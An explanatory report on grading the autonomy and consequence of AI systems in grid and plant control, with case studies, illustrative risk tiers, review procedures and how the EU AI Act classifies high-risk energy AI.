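Two systems with the same approval rule can leave people with very different amounts of control. Write authority is the easiest difference to check. An advisory tool might log in through an account that can also change set points, perhaps because the installer found it convenient. The tool nominally has low autonomy, but a software update or an intruder could turn its advice into commands. The autonomy grade, like the consequence grade, should be based on what the account can do.

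The number of devices matters because an operator can't review many changes as carefully as one. An operator can examine a proposal to open one breaker. If the software proposes new settings for 400 batteries and requires only a single click, the operator can check the total and perhaps a few of the entries, but the click still counts as approval of all 400.

Whether an operator can prevent harm from a bad command depends on whether they have time to notice it, work out what is wrong and respond before the harm occurs. A person watching closed-loop software has a real chance to intervene if a line will overload in 20 minutes, but the right to intervene is of little use if it will overload in 40 seconds.

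Some actions are also much harder to undo than others. An operator can restore a set point in seconds, but a battery that the software emptied at noon may still be empty at the evening peak.

The number of devices and the difficulty of undoing an action also affect how much harm a failure does, so they already count towards the consequence grade. To avoid counting them twice, they should count towards the autonomy grade only to the extent that they affect whether the operator can check that many settings and reverse a bad one in time.

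More automation also doesn't always mean less human control, although a single scale from 1 to 10 implies that it does. When software adjusts a valve every few seconds, the operator may be free to set the limits, watch the result and switch the software off. An operator who has to turn the same valve by hand all night may have less control over the plant as a whole.

EPRI plans a register in which a utility would record each system's permissions, autonomy and risk tier in separate fields. A reviewer could then see these details even if the utility sorts its systems by a single grade.

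### Advice in the control room

Grid operators' own accounts of AI are mostly about advice. For CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a working group of this international association of power engineers surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. It then picked five uses for closer study, based on their maturity and the industry's interest:

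- forecasting renewable generation
- assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance
- managing alarms and drafting reports
- inspecting equipment from images
- relieving overloaded lines

All five can fit into an operator's ordinary workflow. The survey is now more than three years old, so it probably understates current use.

ERCOT's 2025 paper lists two machine-learning tools that the Texas operator already uses. One forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other flags unusual spikes and gaps in market prices. Both tools look advisory, provided no other software acts on their outputs automatically. The paper treats faster emergency decisions and real-time recommendations to operators mainly as potential benefits of machine learning.

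PJM runs the power grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes several projects that the company tried and dropped. One model forecast the flow of power between PJM and its neighbours, and did exceptionally well on some of the connections. PJM planned to put it into service, but ended the project because the team were volunteers and nobody had time to maintain the model.

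Another tool detected disruptions in demand as a storm crossed the region. The staff could watch the anomalies move, but the tool gave them no guidance on how to respond. A third tool processed outage tickets to identify when new equipment was about to go live. Each company wrote its tickets differently, so the text needed too much preparation, and PJM left the job to people.

PJM came closest to an assistant that recommends switching with a method for load shedding, or deliberately disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM told the utility American Electric Power to shed load before more equipment failed, because outages might cascade. PJM's usual tools handle one possible failure and one overloaded element at a time, but during the storm PJM had to deal with 16 transmission outages, 10 possible further failures and several limits at once.

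The proposed method calculates how much load to disconnect to relieve all the limits together. A machine-learning step then groups the local feeders into alternative sets that would achieve this reduction. The method is at about level 3 because it narrows the choice to a few options. Walter and colleagues report that the tests succeeded, but a later internal discussion suggested that an operator would still have to verify any plan before PJM sent it to a transmission owner. The owner's staff would then check it as well.

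Most of these projects were held back by a lack of staff, clean data or a clear action to follow from the result, rather than by poor predictions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds a related weakness in its field, where researchers report how accurate a forecast is but rarely measure what it saved. An accurate advisory tool may therefore have changed little in practice.

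Language models are starting to appear in control-room research. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) presents eGridGPT, a research assistant from the US laboratory now called NLR. It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. Its intended uses include matching incoming SCADA alarms to actions the operator could take and rearranging the display to suit the operator's question. The operator still makes the decisions, and Choi and colleagues consider testing and human oversight crucial. But software that chooses what appears on the screen has some influence on those decisions, the same problem as with the alarm filter.

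### Two valves on a distillation column

The best-known learned controller with write authority runs at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. One of the plant's distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level while the plant uses as much waste heat, and as little steam, as it can. Changes in the weather kept upsetting this balance, and the conventional control system couldn't correct for them, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

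Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the Japanese automation company moved its reinforcement-learning software from advice to control. The software first learned on a simulator. Operators then typed its recommended valve positions into the plant's control system themselves, which is level 4. After that, the companies let it move the valves directly. As the plant raised the autonomy grade, people could compare the software's choices with their own at each stage.

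The direct trial ran for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, the software ran again for almost a year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it. Yokogawa and the plant's owner jointly reported stable operation through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and no off-specification product (Yokogawa, 2023). They also reported that holding the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control, though this isn't a saving for the whole plant.

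The vendor published both accounts, but they don't fit together well on what happened to the control model after a shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. If both refer to the same shutdown, the evidence that the model can tolerate changes to the plant is weaker than the announcement suggests.

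The software works within narrow limits, controlling two valves to keep the level within 5% of its target. The plant has separate safety instrumentation, and staff can stop the AI and return to normal control. During the 35 days, however, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they were allowed to stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. No autonomy scale would have recorded this uncertainty about their authority.

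In a newer installation, the same kind of software controls more. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated controllers now run the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses amine, a chemical solvent, to remove impurities from natural gas. The companies introduced the controllers in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions.

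The companies' own initial results were 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity and fewer manual interventions, but they said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Coordination also adds a kind of failure that a single column doesn't have, because one controller's mistake changes the conditions the others respond to.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a controller for power-station gas turbines among real deployments. The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority and Siemens Energy developed it in 2019 around a digital twin of the turbine's thermodynamics.

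### Twelve settings every five minutes

Google began using machine learning to control cooling in its own data centres. According to the same review, the software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of different cooling actions, and selects the one that should use the least energy while staying within safety limits.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version in enough detail to show what such limits can guarantee. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested it on two plants that supply chilled water for cooling, one for several university buildings and the other for a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These were harder to control than a data centre because demand changed with the number of people in the buildings and each plant had several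 chillers.

Every five minutes the software chooses 12 settings, including temperature targets and which machines to run. It generates about 100,000 combinations that respect fixed limits on the commands. For each one, a group of neural networks predicts the energy use and 24 measured conditions, such as water temperatures. The software discards any combination that fails this test for one of the conditions:

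predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

The uncertainty is the spread among the networks' predictions, and α is a number that sets how cautious the software is. If the limit is 8°C, the average prediction is 7.4°C and α is 2, a spread of 0.2°C gives 7.8°C and the software keeps the combination, while a spread of 0.4°C gives 8.2°C and the software rejects it. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for uncertainty.

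Limits on commands always hold because the software never evaluates a setting outside them, but limits on the resulting conditions hold only if the predictions are right. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions will differ little and the test will pass a bad combination. Luo and colleagues found no way to guarantee these conditions in advance and accepted that small violations would occur. Small violations are tolerable when water runs slightly warm, but much less so when a transmission line is near its limit.

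The building's own control system was a second safeguard. It checked each command before it reached the equipment, and could change the command or switch back to the normal rule-based controller.

Nobody could realistically have approved each setting, because twelve settings every five minutes come to 3,456 a day, and checking them at 30 seconds each would take almost 29 hours. A person could approve each set of 12 as a whole in about two and a half hours a day, but would be less likely to notice one bad value. Useful human control here means choosing the limits beforehand and switching the software off when it goes wrong.

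An autonomy scale could easily miss two other permissions. The software sometimes tried settings whose effects were uncertain, to learn from them. It also retrained every day on the latest data, so the model running on Friday differed slightly from the one staff had seen on Monday. A grid operator might accept closed-loop control but refuse both of these.

To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one, so that both faced similar weather. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These figures come from the companies that built and tested the system, but the comparison is more demanding than the one at Yokkaichi, where the alternative was manual control. The data-centre review also reports cost cuts in the low double digits for early learned cooling compared with manually configured settings.

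A controller's average energy saving is weak evidence of how it will behave in rare conditions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor rule without any diagnostic sign. A controller could save energy on 360 days of the year and still respond badly to a heatwave or a failed sensor on one of the other days.

The table places the main systems on the ten-level scale. The levels are approximate, and the three closed-loop systems share a level even though their reach differs.

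| System | Level | What it can change | What can stop a bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's battery and load forecast | 1 to 2 | Nothing directly | Staff who use the forecast |
| PJM's load-shedding method (tested only) | 3 | Nothing directly | PJM's operator, then the transmission owner |
| Yokkaichi column | 7 or above | Two valves | Operators, normal control, safety instrumentation |
| Fadhili gas plant | 7 or above | Much of a gas treatment unit | The plant's existing safety functions |
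| Chilled-water plants | 7 or above | 12 settings | Checks in the building's control system, which can also switch back to normal control |

### Agents built on language models

The "AI agents" at Fadhili are reinforcement-learning controllers for one process. An agent built on a language model is harder to grade, because its actions depend on the request it receives and the software it can access. EPRI lists such "agentic workflows" among the uses that electricity companies are starting to adopt.

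Operators have reasons to be careful about giving these agents write authority. ERCOT's paper warns that language models have had little training on power-system data, don't adapt well to physical principles, and are less reliable for critical work because of their randomness. It describes them as supporting tools under expert oversight. An expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If so, a utility might not be able to tell afterwards how much its agent had done alone.

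The ten levels describe one decision at a time, but an agent may take 20 steps to answer one request. An agent in a plant's maintenance office, for example, might read sensor histories, draft work orders, submit them and run diagnostic scripts. Reading and drafting carry little risk. But submitting an order may take a pump out of service, and an operator who approves "run diagnostics" may not know that the script can also write a new value to a controller.

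The agent should therefore be graded by the most consequential action it can take without approval, including through other software it can start. Removing a permission lowers the grade more reliably than instructing the agent not to use it. In this example, the plant could let the agent draft orders but not submit them, and give it only scripts that cannot write to equipment. The agent would then be an advisory system, even if it takes many steps on its own to produce a draft.

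## From two grades to a risk tier and a depth of review

The consequence and autonomy grades together place an AI system in a risk tier, which determines how closely the operator examines the system and who has to approve it. Without tiers, every system would get the same review, which would either be too quick to catch most of what can go wrong with software that dispatches batteries or more thorough than a search tool for maintenance records needs.

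Two US projects describe the steps of such a review. Cognito's workbook contains forms that a utility can fill in today. EPRI launched SAFERai.power in 2026, and T&D World lists NERC, PJM, Microsoft and many large utilities among its founding members. By August 2026, EPRI had published a timetable and an outline of a register, a question set and an evidence file. It had yet to publish the questions, the tiers or the rules for assigning them.

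### Intake and the register

A review begins with intake, when someone reports an AI system, planned or already running, and the utility enters it in a register. EPRI's minimum entry will include the system's owner, provider and deployer. It will also include the system's purpose, dependencies, permissions, autonomy, risk tier, approval status and monitoring, and the changes that require a new review.

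Suppose the feeder-battery dispatcher runs 40 batteries. Its owner might be the head of distribution operations, and its purpose might be to reduce the evening peak. Under permissions, the entry would record that the software reads feeder loads and battery charge, and whether it can also send charging commands. Dependencies are easy to leave out, but a fault in the weather feed, the demand forecast, the supplier's servers or the radio link can lead to bad dispatch.

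EPRI also plans open-source tools that use a language model during intake to collect evidence, route questions and draft documents, while people keep the authority to decide. An engineer will still have to check the drafts against the installation, because a model that fills in the permissions field from a supplier's brochure will repeat any mistake in the brochure.

Once the entry exists, the utility sets the two grades. It makes sense to have engineers who know the feeders judge what a bad command would do, and OT security staff look up what the software's account can change. The project team shouldn't set either grade alone, because it wants its system approved.

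### A consequence-by-autonomy table

The tiers in this table are illustrative. Tier 1 gets the lightest review and tier 4 the deepest. A system that acts after a countdown unless someone objects belongs in the closed-loop column.

| Consequence grade | Advisory | Acts after approval | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The low row stays at 1 because the consequence grade already assumes that a bad output has reached the equipment. Letting the software act alone makes a nuisance more likely but no more serious. The high row starts at 2 because operators sometimes follow bad advice.

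Multiplying the two grades gives poor results, although it would be simpler. If each grade runs from 1 to 3, a low-consequence system in closed loop scores 1 × 3 = 3, and a high-consequence system that only advises scores 3 × 1 = 3. Both would get the same review, although only the advisory system could lead someone to black out several feeders.

The table follows the general advice in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory. The paper recommends keeping people involved in high-impact actions and allowing more autonomy in lower-stakes ones. In its examples, an AI system that writes outage messages to customers can run by itself, while one that controls a transmission breaker should have human supervision.

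Each tier then needs a defined review and a named approver. One possible arrangement, also an illustration, adds to the work at each tier:

| Tier | Review | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Register entry and consequence score | The system's owner |
| 2 | Also Cognito's deeper analysis, checked by an engineer from outside the project | Head of the department that will use it |
| 3 | Also evidence about the local installation, and a trial of the approval screen with operators | Heads of operations and OT security |
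| 4 | Also an independent review of the limits and fallback, and a staged start | Executive risk committee |

No grid operator appears to have published tiers that combine consequence with autonomy. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned US utility, publishes a simpler classification, which labels an AI use "high-impact" if it directly affects individual rights or public safety. TVA reports that it has identified no such uses. The label comes from OMB, the White House budget office, which directs federal agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to high-impact AI. Because all of TVA's current uses fall in the same class, its engineers can't use the label to decide which of two forecasting tools needs more testing.

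Alliander's *AI position paper* reports that the Dutch grid company's AI governance includes risk classification and oversight. Alliander will need both if it carries out its plan to control customers' appliances automatically, because it expects there eventually to be millions of them.

*AI systems in the energy sector*, whose co-authors include staff of the French grid operator RTE and of EPRI, instead ranks six AI systems. Its method is based on PROMETHEE II, which compares options two at a time on each criterion and combines the weighted results. The weights come from the revised Simos method, in which people arrange cards in order of importance. A ranking is a good way to decide which system to review first, but it doesn't settle how thorough the review should be, because one system would rank as the riskiest even if all six were harmless.

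### What the reviewers ask

Cognito's deeper analysis starts with decision authority. The utility writes down what the AI system will decide or do, what people will still decide, and when the system should stop and alert someone. The utility also describes the worst state the operation could reach if the AI failed completely, and the manual procedures it would need in that case.

If the dispatcher failed completely, the result might be fairly harmless. The batteries would sit idle and the feeders would carry the evening peak as they did before the project. But if the utility has since connected more customers and relies on the batteries to keep the feeders within their limits, an idle battery could cause an overload. The answer therefore has to describe the grid as it is now.

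Jones and colleagues then have the utility consider three ways an AI system can fail:

- **Availability:** the system is down when people need it. Stewart and colleagues point out that staff can probably locate a fault by hand if the software for it fails, while losing the whole outage management system could leave customers without power for longer.
- **Accuracy:** the output is wrong. A mistaken fault location can send a crew to dig in the wrong place.
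- **Speed:** the output arrives too late. In one of Stewart and colleagues' examples, a battery controller should respond within one second but its data takes five seconds to arrive.

On the form, the utility describes how each applicable failure could happen, what it would do and how the utility would notice it. The form has no line for likelihood, although the workbook lists likelihood ratings among the results of the analysis. A utility that wants to prioritize the failures will have to add the ratings.

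A checklist then covers 17 security risks, grouped under data, the model, suppliers, operation and human factors. Some are attacks, such as feeding the model false readings or tampering with a recommendation before anyone acts on it. Others can arise without an attacker, such as drift, or the bias that people's corrections can introduce when the model retrains on them. For instance, if technicians keep dismissing a certain kind of alarm, a fault-location model might learn to ignore a real fault that looks similar.

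Finally, the utility chooses controls from three groups. Engineering controls are part of the system's design and include a fail-safe, monitoring, manual override, and testing. Operational controls cover operator training, incident response, how often to validate the model, and who can shut it down. Governance controls cover approval, formal performance reviews, contact with regulators, and the records the utility must keep.

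The forms prompt good discussion, but they have no pass mark. A team could write "operators will notice" in every box about detection and still complete the analysis. Jones and colleagues say their questions about controls are not a compliance checklist. The utility therefore needs its own grounds for refusal, such as an accuracy failure that nobody could detect before it did harm.

Cognito also uses the same form for medium and high scores and for every degree of autonomy. The questions in EPRI's U-SAFER set are meant to vary with how consequential the system is, its autonomy and write authority, and where the utility installs it. The answers will go into an AI System Risk File, the minimum evidence for any important use. The file will cover the system's purpose, training data, capabilities, known limits, test results, deployment conditions and any incidents.

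### Who approves, and on what conditions

The person who approves a system and the person who can switch it off should usually be at different levels of the organisation. Approving closed-loop control commits the whole company to a risk, so senior managers should do it. The operator on shift needs clear authority to switch the software off, because that may be urgent in the middle of the night. At Yokkaichi, nobody had settled this in advance, and operators phoned because they weren't sure whether they could stop the AI.

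At TVA, the chief AI officer and the Enterprise Risk Council oversee the use of AI, according to TVA's *Artificial Intelligence*. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Britain's energy regulator, calls for "robust independent challenge", which could come from the board or from effective management. It accepts less formal arrangements in small organisations. Independence is hard to arrange in a municipal utility with only two engineers, so borrowing a reviewer from a neighbouring utility may be the practical answer.

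Ofgem also says that AI systems can't be fully tested or explained, which is a good reason to attach conditions to approval. An approval for the dispatcher might specify the feeders and batteries it may use, its maximum charging power, the fallback, and an expiry date.

Where the model runs can be another condition. Stewart and colleagues match public cloud services to low-consequence uses, a cloud model with data kept on site to moderate ones, and computers on the utility's premises to more serious ones. For high-consequence uses, they suggest running the model in the field device itself, where it can respond quickly and keep working if communications fail. But field devices have little computing power, so the utility may have to use a smaller model. Running a model locally also doesn't make its output more likely to be correct.

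*Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an opinion article in the trade publication EEPower, proposes one condition for all AI on the grid. A person would have authority over every action that changes the state of the grid, and a tamper-proof record would cover every step. The article also accepts actions that follow a "human-approved protocol", which leaves room for closed-loop control. The dispatcher could act alone within limits that a person had approved months earlier, so how strict the rule is depends on how narrow those limits are.

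### The battery dispatcher in three modes

The dispatcher's autonomy grade changes across the three modes, but its consequence grade is high in all of them because charging every battery at the evening peak would overload the same feeders no matter who sent the command.

The dispatcher is in tier 2 when it serves as an adviser and only displays a charging plan. The reviewers work through Cognito's analysis and confirm that the software's account can only read data. They also check that the operator can see the feeder loads on a separate screen, because an operator who sees only the plan cannot spot a bad one.

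If the software sends the commands after the operator approves them, the dispatcher moves to tier 3 and now has write authority. The reviewers need to know whether the operator can sensibly check 40 settings at once, and whether the commands that reach the batteries match the ones on the screen. They also test what happens to an old proposal. A plan that was safe at 16:45 may overload a feeder if the operator approves it at 17:15, so each proposal should expire after a few minutes and the batteries should then keep to a safe default.

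The dispatcher reaches tier 4 when it runs in closed loop, and reviewers then have to find something to replace the operator's judgement. Stewart and colleagues suggest a simple rule-based checker that blocks commands that would break a limit. Suppose a feeder can carry 10 megawatts and its customers are using 8.5. The checker would allow up to 1.5 megawatts of charging and reject a command for 3.

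The checker can still fail if its measurements are wrong. If it uses the same faulty sensor as the AI, and that sensor reads 6 megawatts instead of 8.5, the checker will allow 4 megawatts of charging and the feeder will carry 12.5 megawatts, a quarter more than its limit. The reviewers should therefore require a separate sensor for the checker, or a fixed rule that the batteries never charge between, say, 17:00 and 21:00. The fixed rule prevents some safe charging, but it works even when every sensor is wrong.

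Tier 4 also requires a staged start. Stewart and colleagues recommend first running the AI in shadow mode, where it works alongside the human operators for some months but nobody acts on its suggestions. After that, people approve each action. Closed-loop control follows only for specific functions that have met clear criteria, such as recommendations that proved correct 99% of the time.

That figure alone would be too weak a criterion for the dispatcher. If the dispatcher makes a plan every five minutes, it makes 288 a day, so a 1% error rate means about three bad plans a day. They might be harmless at four in the morning, or they might all come during the evening peak. A better criterion would set a separate limit on errors that could overload a feeder.

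### What forces a new review

An approval applies to the system as the reviewers saw it. EPRI intends each register entry to list the changes that require a reassessment, but it has not published a standard list. For the dispatcher, a reasonable one would include:

- any new write authority, or a change from approval to a countdown
- more batteries or feeders than the approval allows
- a new model, or new data sources for the existing one
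- major changes to the local grid, such as a new solar farm
- an incident, or a fall in accuracy below the agreed level

The first item matters most because a small change to the settings can move the system up a tier. EPRI treats autonomy as something the utility has to govern, using stronger safeguards as the system gains access and reach. Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review for the British government published in September 2026, also recommends clear governance of increasing autonomy.

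Retraining is harder to handle. EEPower's article recommends logging every retrained model like a change to a protection relay's settings, for which utilities already have procedures. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), which reports on discussions in February, likewise calls for records that let users see what the system changed and why. But an engineer can't judge a retrained neural network by reading the changes, as they can with a relay setting, when the network differs in what may be millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

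The utility also cannot fully review every new version if the software retrains daily, as it did in the chilled-water trials. It could instead approve the retraining procedure once, including fixed tests that each new version must pass before it takes over. A version that fails, or that behaves very differently from the last one, would go back to the reviewers. For models that change less often, Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or revalidating perhaps every year, or after major changes to the system.

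### When the consequence grade already includes autonomy

A tier is only as reliable as the grades used to assign it. A utility that uses a tier from Cognito's catalogue as the consequence grade in the table counts human review twice.

This can make the result too lenient. Suppose a utility gives a demand forecast a medium consequence grade because the catalogue lists it as Moderate, and then connects it directly to the dispatch software. The table puts the system in tier 3, but the Moderate rating was justified by staff having hours to correct errors, which they no longer have. Without that time, the consequence grade might well be high, which would put the system in tier 4.

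The double counting can also make a review too heavy. A tool that only recommends new protection settings to an engineer might inherit the catalogue's Highest rating for changing them automatically, even though the engineer has a week to check them. The consequence grade would probably stay high, because a wrong relay setting can damage equipment, but the advisory column would then lower the tier to 2.

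Setting the consequence grade afresh, and using the catalogue only as a guide to likely harms, avoids both errors. This takes more work and will raise the grade of many advisory systems. That is acceptable as long as the autonomy grade then lowers the tier where people actually check the output.

### Many small systems with one model

Stewart and colleagues list among the operational risks of AI synchronised responses that could destabilise frequency or voltage. Suppose 60 small battery sites each run a copy of the same model, and each can change its output by 2 megawatts. None could do much harm alone, so each might get a low grade and a tier 1 review. If the same error in processing a weather forecast makes all 60 charge at once, demand rises by 120 megawatts.

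A utility can catch this by grading the shared model as a single system, based on everything its copies could do together. CIP-002 does something similar when it adds up the generating units that share one control system. The dependencies field in EPRI's register would make the copies easy to find if each entry named the underlying model and data feeds as well as the product.

Grading the group correctly doesn't prevent the failure. Stewart and colleagues recommend using several models with different designs, or keeping traditional control as a backup, so that no AI system becomes a single point of failure. Different models cost more to buy and maintain, and they may still fail together if they use the same forecast. For a small utility, it may be cheaper to install updates at a few sites first and to limit how fast the batteries' combined output can change.

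Variety also has risks. Stewart and colleagues cite a study from RAND, a US research organisation, that found operators' decisions can become misaligned if some have AI assistance and others do not. A single utility can't see which models its neighbours use, so only a supplier, a regional grid operator or a regulator could detect that ten utilities depend on the same one.

### AI that arrives in an update

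Intake works only if someone knows there is something to report. According to EEPower's article, most utilities use more AI than their leaders realise. It is often embedded in suppliers' platforms and control systems, with no single person responsible for it. The article gives no figures, but the claim is plausible given how many grid products now include AI.

Its remedy is an inventory of every AI-enabled system in the utility's operations. Regulators may start to require something similar. In March 2026, the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened an inquiry into AI in the operations of energy and water utilities (*Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026). EEPower reports that the commission directed utilities to detail how they use AI in areas such as planning, forecasting and storm response.

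A complete inventory could become unmanageable because ordinary office software now contains AI. OMB considers it impracticable to report every off-the-shelf use individually, so its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets US federal agencies certify listed uses on a form. They must still report each high-impact use separately. TVA's *Consolidated Artificial Intelligence Inventory* lists 21 commercial off-the-shelf uses. A utility could do the same for office software, but anything connected to OT should have its own entry.

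An inventory also goes out of date with the next update. A utility can require suppliers to announce new AI features in advance and deliver them switched off. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO* suggests basing a request for proposals on the results of an assessment. Stewart and colleagues note, though, that smaller utilities often lack the bargaining power to make suppliers change their products. Those utilities can at least test updates on a spare device before installing them and block any new network connections until someone has explained them.

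### Owners who understate autonomy

A project team has a reason to understate its system's autonomy. In the table, calling the closed-loop dispatcher "operator-approved" moves it from tier 4 to tier 3 and avoids the independent review. The team may do this without being dishonest, by describing how it expects people to use the software even though the configuration allows much more.

Evidence from outside the team is the main protection. EPRI's separation of provider evidence from deployer evidence would help, because a reviewer who sees the system described as "advisory" in one file and an account with write authority in the other knows what to investigate.

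The reviewers can't tell from permissions whether an approval step has become a formality, but they could look at a sample of approvals after a few months. If operators accept nearly every 40-battery plan within two seconds, they can't be checking the settings, and the utility should grade the system as closed loop. But operators may need only a moment to check a change to one familiar setting, so the reviewers should talk to them before changing the grade.

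### The cost of a slow review

A heavy review can also do harm by delaying a tool that would have prevented outages. Stewart and colleagues argue that manual work can become a bottleneck in an emergency, that overloaded operators make more mistakes, and that slow analysis can come too late to prevent a problem. To compare the risks, they rate what could happen if a utility does without AI as well as if the AI goes wrong.

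| Use | If the AI goes wrong | If the utility does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Fault detection and location | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

By these ratings, the case against delay is strongest for finding faults. A slow review could leave a fallen line undetected in an area prone to wildfires. The case is much weaker for autonomous control, where the harm from a bad system exceeds the harm from waiting. However, the ratings are the judgement of Stewart and colleagues and don't come from outage records. They also compare AI with manual work, although many utilities already have conventional software that does part of the job.

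Cognito includes questions about the risk of carrying on without AI, but makes them optional. They should be compulsory in tiers 3 and 4, where the review takes longest and a delay is most likely to matter. The answers should include a number where possible, such as the hours of lost supply the tool would have prevented last year. Without one, an enthusiastic project team could use the questions to argue for skipping the review.

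A utility can avoid much of the delay without a lighter review. The dispatcher can run in shadow mode from the first week, since that requires no write authority, and the results give reviewers better evidence than a supplier's presentation. The advisory version can go into service after its tier 2 review while the closed-loop version is still in tier 4. Ofgem has also proposed a technical sandbox, a controlled environment where energy companies could test AI systems before using them on the live network. Small utilities that can't afford their own test systems would probably gain the most from such a sandbox.

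## Which systems the law singles out

A utility sets its own risk tiers, but it cannot choose which of its systems a law covers. The European Union, South Korea and the US state of Montana all have statutes that cover AI in energy supply or critical infrastructure, while Great Britain relies on guidance. The tests for which systems are covered differ enough that the same software can be subject to heavy legal duties in one place and none in another.

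### Two routes into the EU's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. For an energy company, most of its requirements depend on whether a system is "high-risk". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the two ways a system can qualify under Article 6. The first applies to AI that is a product covered by EU product-safety law, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second applies to systems whose intended use is listed in Annex III.

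Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These components are included because their failure could put life and health at risk on a large scale, according to the Act's explanatory text (*Recital 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

An oil refinery or chemical works mostly falls outside point 2, because it doesn't supply any of the four services. Its AI can still be high-risk through the product route, for instance if a boiler's pressure safety device relies on a learned model. Under the political deal of May 2026, however, AI in machinery has to comply only with machinery safety rules, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

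The Commission's draft adds the condition that the deployer must be a "critical entity", which a member state designates under a separate directive on resilience, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* lists suppliers, network operators, electricity producers, market operators and market participants as candidates. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission company and unregulated at a small local one. A utility can ask for high-risk compliance in the tender without telling its supplier that it is a critical entity.

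### What counts as a safety component

Everything in point 2 depends on the term "safety component", and the EU changed its definition in July 2026. The amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers a component in either of two cases:

- it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property
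- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property

The European Parliament and Council made the amendment in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recitals, the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. A system intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or user assistance does not count as having a "safety function" under the recitals. The provider decides the system's intended purpose.

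This exclusion applies only to the first case. The second remains in the definition and doesn't depend on the provider's intent. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. A controller sold purely to save energy may still be a safety component if a fault in it could hurt someone.

For infrastructure, however, the Commission's draft is narrower than the definition. According to McCann FitzGerald, a system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure or supervises another system that does. Protection can mean detecting danger, detecting maintenance needs that directly threaten the infrastructure, or preventing, limiting or mitigating harm. Systems that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify, nor do those used solely for cyber security.

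Recital 55 adds that a safety component of infrastructure is one the infrastructure can function without. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples for companies, counts an AI system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component because the bridge works without it, and compares the system to an emergency button. This definition suits alarms well but is awkward for grid control, where the network often needs the software most able to cause an accident in order to run.

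The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, before the new definition existed, and consultation closed on 23 July, one day before the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal. The Florence School of Regulation expects the final version by the end of 2026. Even that version won't settle how to interpret the Act, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

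### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. A system that profiles individuals can't use the exemption.

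The provider decides for itself whether a system is exempt from high-risk classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), before the system goes on the market, the provider must document its purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for exemption applies, and why it involves no profiling. The provider must also register the system. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Authorities can penalize a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

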